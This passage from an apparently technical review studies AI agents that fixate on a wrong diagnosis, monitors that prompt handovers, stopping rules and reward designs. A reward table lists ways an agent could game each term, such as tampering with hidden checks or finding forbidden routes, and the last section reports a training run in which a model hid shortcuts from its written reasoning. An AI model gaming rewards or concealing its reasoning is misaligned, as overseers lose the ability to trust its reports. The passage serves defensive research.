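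The form may be part of the cause. Its seven fields cover the category of the problem, a summary, evidence, attempts, the obstacle, the requested action and the condition for resuming. None covers finished work, but a developer could easily add a field for it.

These ratings don't show whether the tickets were accurate or whether a person could have used them. Terra saw only the task and the ticket, and Chen and colleagues did not compare its ratings with human ones. Terra also rated 92.1 percent of its own tickets sufficient, the highest share for any model, which may reflect better tickets or a preference for its own style.

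### A monitor that gathers the evidence

Because Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its scaffold. The monitor follows fixed rules and reads only what the agent can see. If an edit fails, a file listing shows that another user owns the file, and the system refuses to change the file's permissions, the monitor combines these facts in a reminder. It also supplies a ticket with the errors and attempts filled in. The agent still decides whether to continue.

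The comparison used 102 new coding tasks with five kinds of lasting obstacle. When an agent handed the task over, a script removed the obstacle once and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. The monitor raised handovers from 16.3 to 42.5 percent of runs and final repairs from 7.6 to 21.8 percent.

| Obstacle | Handovers without and with the monitor | Repairs without and with the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
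| Source code not writable | 4 → 79 | 2 → 43 |
| Source code not readable | 12 → 51 | 4 → 26 |
| File system read-only | 2 → 14 | 0 → 7 |
| Disk full | 3 → 14 | 1 → 9 |
| Environment lost early | 62 → 59 | 32 → 26 |

Each row covers 102 tasks. Repairs rose most where the rules matched the obstacle well. The monitor sent no reminders about a lost environment and brought no gain there. It sent none because it is impossible to tell from repeated connection errors alone whether the loss is permanent or temporary. The gains also depend on someone removing the obstacle promptly. Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the prepared ticket.

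On tasks without a fault, the monitor failed a no-harm test that the researchers had set beforehand. The agent solved 73 of 149 tasks with the monitor and 75 without it, and the researchers could not rule out a loss larger than the three points they allowed. But the monitor sent no reminders in these runs, so the small difference was probably chance.

### Setting a stopping rule

A stopping rule has to weigh the cost of a needless handover against the cost of continued failure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a simple version. If a handover costs $c_h$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$, the agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below

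$$1-\frac{c_h}{c_w}$$

If an error costs four times as much as a handover, the threshold is 75 percent. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) also includes the cost of the remaining steps and the chance that the helper gets it wrong. Let $\gamma$ be the cost of a handover, $L$ the cost of failure, $\kappa$ the cost of a step, and $T-t$ the number of steps left. If the helper succeeds with probability $q$ and the agent with probability $b$, handing over is cheaper when

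$$\gamma+(1-q)L < (T-t)\kappa+(1-b)L$$

Take the nightly database job described earlier, and count a minute of delay and a minute of an administrator's time as equal. Suppose a handover costs 30 minutes, a job still broken in the morning costs 240, and the administrator succeeds 95 percent of the time. The agent has 16 steps left at half a minute each. The total expected cost of handing over is then

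$$30+0.05\times240=42 \text{ minutes}$$

Carrying on to the end costs $8+240(1-b)$ minutes, so the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below about 86 percent.

This comparison leaves out the option of trying one more thing and handing over only if it fails. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a handover costs $H$ in total, the attempt is worthwhile when

$$c+(1-p)H<H, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{H}$$

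After the load monitor showed an idle database, the agent ran the job again with a 600-second limit. A run that times out takes ten minutes, so it needed at least a $10/42$, or 24 percent, chance of success to be worth trying. The overload explanation had only a 14 percent chance of being right, so the agent should not have run the job again. Comparing the two database addresses took one half-minute call and needed only about a 1 percent chance of leading to a repair to be worthwhile, so the agent should have done that before contacting anyone. Once the new machine rejected its account, no permitted action could help, and the agent was right to hand the task over at once.

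The value of $c$ should include possible damage. If the long run also had a 1 percent chance of corrupting records that would take 3,000 minutes to restore, this would add 30 minutes to $c$, and the run would need a 95 percent chance of success. The calculation applies only to actions within the agent's authority, so it can never justify using another team's password.

The agent's own estimate of $p$ may be unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the conditions. The models tended to hand over when the chance of being right fell below a threshold, which ranged from about 53 to over 90 percent depending on the model. When GPT-5-mini was told the relative costs and given more room to reason, it decided correctly whether to hand over 87.1 percent of the time,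 up from 64.7 percent. But the models in these tests received a figure for the prediction's likely accuracy, which an agent facing a new fault does not have.

A developer can instead use past runs to estimate the chance that retrying will work, and limit retries accordingly. Suppose 60 percent of connection faults are temporary, and each retry clears a temporary fault half the time.

| Retries that have failed | Chance the fault is temporary | Chance the next retry works |
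|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |

If handing the task over takes 42 minutes, a two-minute retry is worthwhile only if it has at least about a 5 percent chance of success, so the agent should retry up to four times before handing over. If each retry takes five minutes, it should hand over after three.

### Comparison with calling for help in a crisis

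Anesthesiologists practice limiting airway attempts in crisis resource management for a similar reason, since each failure is grounds to expect less from the next attempt. But each attempt also puts a patient short of oxygen in more danger, while a harmless retry by an agent may be no worse than the one before. An agent's limit can therefore be looser when retries are quick and safe, and should be tighter when they can do damage.

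Unlike a handover tool, a limit does not depend on the agent recognizing that it is stuck. The obstacles in ImpasseBench usually produced explicit error messages. An agent fixated on a wrong diagnosis expects its next adjustment to work, so it has no reason to ask for help. In the database case, a monitor looking for refused edits would have found none, but a limit on timeouts would have stopped the agent.

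The scaffold can count the agent's attempts, as a colleague might in an operating room. It should count every failure to reach the goal, even when the agent tries a different approach each time.

An anesthesiologist who calls for help keeps treating the patient until it arrives, whereas calling for help with the ImpasseBench tool ends the run. Stopping immediately is safe for a code repair, which can wait, but an agent halfway through moving a live database should first leave the database in a stable state.

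A handover can spread a wrong diagnosis. The Difficult Airway Society's model handover lists what the team has tried without proposing a cause. The ImpasseBench ticket has a field for what is blocking the agent, which works well for a locked folder. In the database job, the agent might have entered "database overloaded" in that field, and the administrator might have started by looking for the load. For an unexplained failure, the failure record described earlier would make a better ticket.

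## Training agents to revise a failed hypothesis

Training can make an agent better at changing course after a failure, but rewarding only task completion does not do this reliably. It improved recovery from errors in some experiments but made agents hold more firmly to their first judgment in another. Rewards for gathering evidence and for stopping at the right time have worked in small tasks where researchers know the hidden answer and can calculate what the evidence supports.

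### A reward with six terms

In the nightly database job, a good agent would run tests that can tell one explanation from another, drop the overload hypothesis once the load monitor shows an idle database, and hand over when the new machine rejects its account. A reward for the finished task pays for none of this directly. One possible reward that does, which nobody has tested, is

$$R=F+aI-vV+hH-cN-uU$$

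The lowercase letters are weights that the developer chooses.

| Term | What it measures | How an agent could exploit it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 1 if hidden checks confirm the finished task | Tampers with the checks, or guesses the cause and gets lucky | Keep the checks out of reach, and give several faults the same symptoms |
| $I$ | How far the agent's tests raised the probability of the true cause | Keeps testing when it could already make the repair | Charge for each call |
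| $V$ | Actions that rely on a refuted explanation, plus explanations dropped while the evidence favored them | Avoids any test that could refute its explanation | Make $a$ large enough that such tests pay |
| $H$ | 1 for a handover when no permitted action can work, −1 for a needless one | Hands over every hard task, if most training tasks are blocked | Include many solvable tasks and temporary faults |
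| $N$ | Number of tool calls | Skips checks and answers early | Keep $c$ small |
| $U$ | Unauthorized requests | Finds a forbidden route that the rules do not detect | Restrict permissions, and have people review samples |

The term for tests needs the most care. Let $z$ be the true cause, $b_0(z)$ its probability before the agent's first test, and $b_T(z)$ its probability after the last one. Then

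$$I=\log_2\frac{b_T(z)}{b_0(z)}$$

Researchers who planted the fault can calculate these probabilities from the results the agent has seen, regardless of what the agent writes about them. Rewarding any fall in uncertainty would be simpler, but it would penalize an agent for discovering that it was wrong. Suppose overload starts with a probability of 80 percent and four rival causes, including the wrong address, start at 5 percent each. Two results that count against overload lower it to 14 percent and raise each rival to about 22 percent. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises from 1.1 to 2.3 bits. But the true cause is now about four times as likely, so $I$ is 2.1 and the agent earns a reward for both tests.

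$V$ is a penalty because a bonus for revising would pay the agent to start with an explanation it expects to drop.

The weight $h$ determines how sure the agent should be that a task is blocked before it hands the task over. Suppose $h$ is 0.3, the agent finishes 70 percent of the tasks that are not blocked, and calls barely reduce its reward. If its only choices are to hand over now or carry on to the end, handing over gives a higher expected reward once the chance that the task is blocked exceeds 77 percent. With $h$ at 0.1, the threshold is 89 percent.

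This reward works only where researchers can list the possible causes and mark the evidence point. Developers would therefore have to train agents on planted faults and hope that the behavior carries over to real ones.

### What a reward for the finished task teaches

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train self-correction in 2024. Their method, SCoRe, had a model answer each question twice and gave it extra reward when the second answer fixed the first. The model received no new evidence between answers, so it learned to check its work. This is easier to train than revising an explanation in response to a result.

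Agents that have to gather evidence can improve without learning to use it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, trained an agent to question a simulated patient and choose among possible answers to a medical question, with a reward that depended only on the final result. The agent's score rose from 41.25 to 61.00. When the researchers replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown", the untrained agent's score fell to 30.50 and the trained agent's only to 55.50. The trained agent therefore scored higher without the patient's replies than the untrained agent had with them.

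After training, a measure of how closely the agent kept to its first judgment rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues describe this as a more stubborn pattern. Some of the rise is probably harmless, because an agent whose first judgments are better has less to revise. But the trained agent's performance also fell less when the replies were removed, which suggests that it relied on them less.

According to the researchers, an agent that interprets replies badly gains little from asking a good question, so training does not reinforce good questions. Because the agent then gets few informative replies, it also gets little practice interpreting them. To address this, the researchers still reward the final result but shift credit within each run toward steps that simple checks rate as useful, such as a question that brought out a new fact. The largest gain across nine tasks was 60 points.

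In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of reward can also teach a model to revise at the right time. They trained small language models on puzzles such as opening a chest. The key normally works four times in five, but in 5 percent of cases the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will open it. One failure raises the chance of a changed lock to 21 percent, and a second raises it to 57 percent. When only one attempt is left, switching tools is the better choice if that chance is above 44 percent, as it is after the second failure.

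Before reinforcement learning, the models assigned the hammer a probability of 22 percent after one failure and 56 percent after two, close to the true odds. After training, the figures were 10 percent and 77 percent. The models had become more persistent after one failure, which was weak evidence, and more flexible after two, which were strong evidence. This change counters both vagabonding and fixation.

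This worked only if the model already switched fairly often. The researchers varied how often the player switched after two failures in the examples from which the models first learned. When the player switched in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups taught the model to switch, but none of 90 runs did when the player switched in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Training even lowered the small probability that these models gave the hammer, by between a quarter and a half.

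The method compares several attempts at the same problem, and a group teaches switching only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt in group $i$ does so, and each group has $n$ attempts, the expected number of useful groups is

$$E=\sum_i\left[1-(1-q_i)^n\right]$$

A run had an even chance of learning to switch after about 35 useful groups, which explains why 102,400 attempts could be plenty or too few. In groups of 256, they covered only 400 problems, about 20 of which had a changed lock, and one run in ten succeeded. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised this to ten in ten. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs also learned the switch that none of the earlier 90 runs had learned.

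These models had at most 85 million parameters, and every puzzle had the same structure, so the figure of 35 will not apply to a modern agent. More generally, a reward cannot reinforce a revision the agent never makes. Agents that train language models rarely change strategy, which leaves few successful switches to reinforce. To get more examples of switching, Lim and colleagues propose copying a run partway through, letting one copy continue and ordering the other to switch, then training on the difference in results. They have not tested this, and each comparison could take hours of computing.

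Outcome rewards can improve recovery when the failure is obvious. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after training with these rewards, on a grid game and on coding tasks. In ordinary situations, the trained model chose the better next action in only 42.8 percent of game states and 46.8 percent of coding states. The researchers then inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn.

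| After an inserted error | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grid game completed | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Coding task completed | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The researchers had made the mistake for the model, so it did not have to abandon an explanation of its own. The training also seems to have taught the model to fix mistakes more than to avoid them. On the coding tasks, the reward for whole runs rose during training while the average quality of individual steps fell, and the trained model's advantage shrank when it had few turns. Such an agent may be poorly suited to work in which a single wrong action does lasting damage.

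### Rewarding evidence along the way

Crediting individual steps can make a large difference even when the reward stays the same. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a secret number by asking questions. The reward was mainly the share of remaining numbers that each answer ruled out. One version of the model received credit for each question separately, and the other received the total for the whole game.

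| | Untrained | Credit for the whole game | Credit for each question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Games solved | 8.0% | 14.7% | 45.3% |
| Questions that ruled nothing out, though not repeats | 38.6% | 39.2% | 18.6% |
| Games solved despite such a question | 6.4% | 9.3% | 31.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model with no special training for the game, solved 43.1 percent. But the game does not test fixation well, because all the numbers are equally likely at the start and the agent has no favorite explanation to give up.

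The reward can also favor inefficient questioning. With eight numbers left, three questions that each halve the list earn 1.5 in total, while seven questions that each remove one number earn 1.7. Nath and colleagues add a bonus for solving the game efficiently, which works against this. The logarithm in $I$ avoids the problem because finding one number among eight earns 3 in total, however many questions it takes.

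In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) rewarded the decision to stop or continue. In one of their tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If the cylinder could still be under either of two cups, the agent loses almost nothing by lifting another, but loses about 7 points by naming one, even if the guess is right. With a reward for the final answer, the same guess would earn points half the time.

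The researchers trained three models that work with images and tested them on three benchmarks, two of them new to the models. Performance improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percent on average. The share of runs in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8 to 51 percent, from 0.4 to 12 percent, and from 36 to 74 percent.

The trained agents learned to act on what they already believed. They did not get better at reading evidence, since they were no more accurate than untrained agents at the same level of evidence, and they did not choose more informative steps. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent had just written that several answers were possible, untrained agents still chose one of them in 3 to 68 percent of cases, and trained agents in 0.1 to 2.2 percent. This suggests that training can make agents' actions more consistent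 with their beliefs. It would not help an agent that mistakes a stalled gripper for contact with the floor of a box, because that agent believes it has sufficient evidence.

### Learning when to stop

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of 17 models, found that the ability to recognize when not to act was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. Training therefore probably needs one reward for finishing a task and a separate one for handing it over.

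The simplest method is to score a wrong answer lower than a refusal. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on futile reasoning, gives a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a right answer earns 1, attempting the problem has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of success exceeds 50 percent. A different 2026 paper with the same main title gives the model a fixed positive reward for stopping, which developers can adjust to make the model stop more or less often.

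Models rarely refuse on their own, so training has few refusals to learn from. The paper on futile reasoning adds more by replacing the final answer in failed attempts with a refusal and including the altered attempts in the training data. This would be risky with agents, because an attempt can fail for a temporary reason. A developer should alter only runs that already contain enough evidence that the obstacle is lasting, or the agent will learn to hand over tasks it could finish.

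Some models can already predict failure well enough for the scaffold to act on it. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure cut token use in failed runs by 28 to 64 percent but lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* argues that better estimates of success matter more than a better rule for using them, so it may be best to start by training models to estimate success more accurately.

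### Training on failed runs

Developers can also train a model on examples of recovery. *PALADIN* (2025) inserted timeouts, malformed outputs and other tool failures into recorded runs and used GPT-5 to write the recoveries, producing more than 50,000 examples. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) instead starts from the model's own failed calls. A second model, trained to imitate realistic error messages, adds a diagnosis, and the original model practices continuing from there. Such examples could supply the successful recoveries that reinforcement learning needs. However, most of the failures are tool calls that were faulty or failed by chance, and an agent can correct a call without questioning its explanation of the problem.

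*LEAF* fine-tuned four robot policies (models that turn camera images directly into arm movements) on 511 runs, all successful, and tested them on 31 new versions of the tasks. The best policy solved five on the first attempt, and none solved more than seven within three. In the failures the researchers inspected, a small slip moved the arm into a position that the successful runs hardly covered, and the policy could not recover.

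Adding failed runs to the training data made the results worse. The researchers labeled each run as a success or a failure during training and asked the agent for a successful run during the test.

| Policy | Solved within three attempts, trained on successes | Trained on successes and failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 of 31 | 2 of 31 |
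| DM0.5-MEM | 6 of 31 | 1 of 31 |

This is weak evidence against learning from failure in general. The amount of training stayed the same, so the policies saw fewer successful runs, and the labels did not show where a run had gone wrong. The policies also kept no memory between attempts, so they could not have used a lesson from an earlier failure.

### Model or scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot repair the way agents reason. They measured reasoning ability with separate questions and found that it accounted for 41.4 percent of the explained variation in scientific agents' success, compared with 30.1 percent for the type and scope of the task and 1.5 percent for the scaffold.

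Such shares depend on how much the compared options differ. The study had only two scaffolds, both generic. One had the model write its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, and the other used a structured format for the calls, but the loop around the model was otherwise the same. The models differed much more, since GPT-4o came out over a year before Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1.5 percent therefore means that the format of the calls hardly mattered, not that a scaffold built against fixation would achieve little. *LEAF* fits this reading, because the choice among generic scaffolds made little difference there too, while the LEAF-Lite rules clearly helped.

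Ríos-García and colleagues base a second argument on giving agents part of an earlier transcript. They ran every task 15 times to collect successful and failed attempts, then started new attempts from an early or late point in one of these. The agent had the reasoning, tool calls and results up to that point in its context.

In tasks with a known procedure, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate, while steps from failed runs made little difference. In chemical synthesis planning and in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, early steps from a successful run did not help. The success rate rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps of the run.

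The researchers call this an extreme form of scaffolding, and it shows that a good start is not enough for these models. But a transcript shows an agent what someone did without requiring it to continue the same way. A scaffold can require a prediction before each test, or block a third attempt based on the same choice. The experiment included no such requirements.

Sin and colleagues report that a scaffold that rejected an agent's first answer did not stop the agent from guessing early, because the scaffold could not interpret the observations and so could not determine whether the evidence was sufficient. A scaffold can force an agent to look again, but the model still has to understand what it finds. Ríos-García and colleagues recommend training reasoning directly. The results on evidence and stopping support that recommendation, though they come from much simpler tasks than the scientific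 ones.

### Comparison with simulator training

An agent in reinforcement learning learns from its own runs, much as an anesthesiologist in a crisis resource management session learns by working through an emergency and making mistakes. *Fission-GRPO* is an especially close parallel because it returns the agent to its own failed call. *PALADIN* is more like studying other people's emergencies alongside model answers.

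Credit for each question, as in *ECHO*, does part of what a debriefing does for a doctor. It identifies which of the model's steps helped, much as an instructor might when reviewing a recording. The instructor also asks what the doctor was thinking. A developer can ask a model the same thing, but rewarding the answer would train the model to give convincing explanations, which may not be the real reasons for what it did.

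The varied scenarios in crisis training correspond to varied training tasks for agents, but the scale is very different. Doctors attend a few sessions and bring a general understanding of physiology to each, whereas the puzzle models made 102,400 attempts per training run to learn when to put down a key. The parts of crisis training that concern teams, such as a nurse learning to challenge a doctor, apply to a single agent only by analogy. Crisis training has not clearly reduced fixation in doctors, so a method's resemblance to it is not evidence that the method will work for agents.

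### Transfer and concealment

A model may learn to pass the tests it trains on without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce misbehavior in older Claude models (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Training on cases like those in a test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task quite different from the test, cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents and stories about good conduct also helped.

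These experiments concerned ethical conduct, so they do not show that the same approach would reduce fixation. But they illustrate why a higher score on *LEAF* after training on similar hidden traps would be weak evidence that an agent fixates less elsewhere. A developer could instead train an agent on software faults and test it on robots or laboratory work. Explaining to the model why a failed prediction should lower confidence, or having it advise other stuck agents, might generalize better than practice on traps alone, but nobody has compared them.

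A reward that depends on what the agent writes can also hide the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google cites this run to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

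The same could happen with fixation. If a developer penalized sentences such as "the monitor is probably out of date", the agent could stop writing them and still rerun the job with a longer time limit. Readers of the transcript would then lose the clearest sign that the agent had explained the evidence away.

For this reason $V$ should count actions that depend on a refuted explanation and ignore what the agent writes about it. Sin and colleagues built their reward this way. It does not depend on the line where the agent lists the answers it considers possible, but training still changes that line along with the action. An agent could learn to write a list that fits its action, so developers should keep comparing such statements with the evidence.

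Researchers could check for concealment by having the versions of an agent from before and after training continue the same failed runs. They would record how often each version keeps the choice that caused the failure and how often its written reasoning mentions the contrary evidence. If the new version keeps that choice as often as the old one but no longer mentions the evidence, the training has made fixation harder to see.
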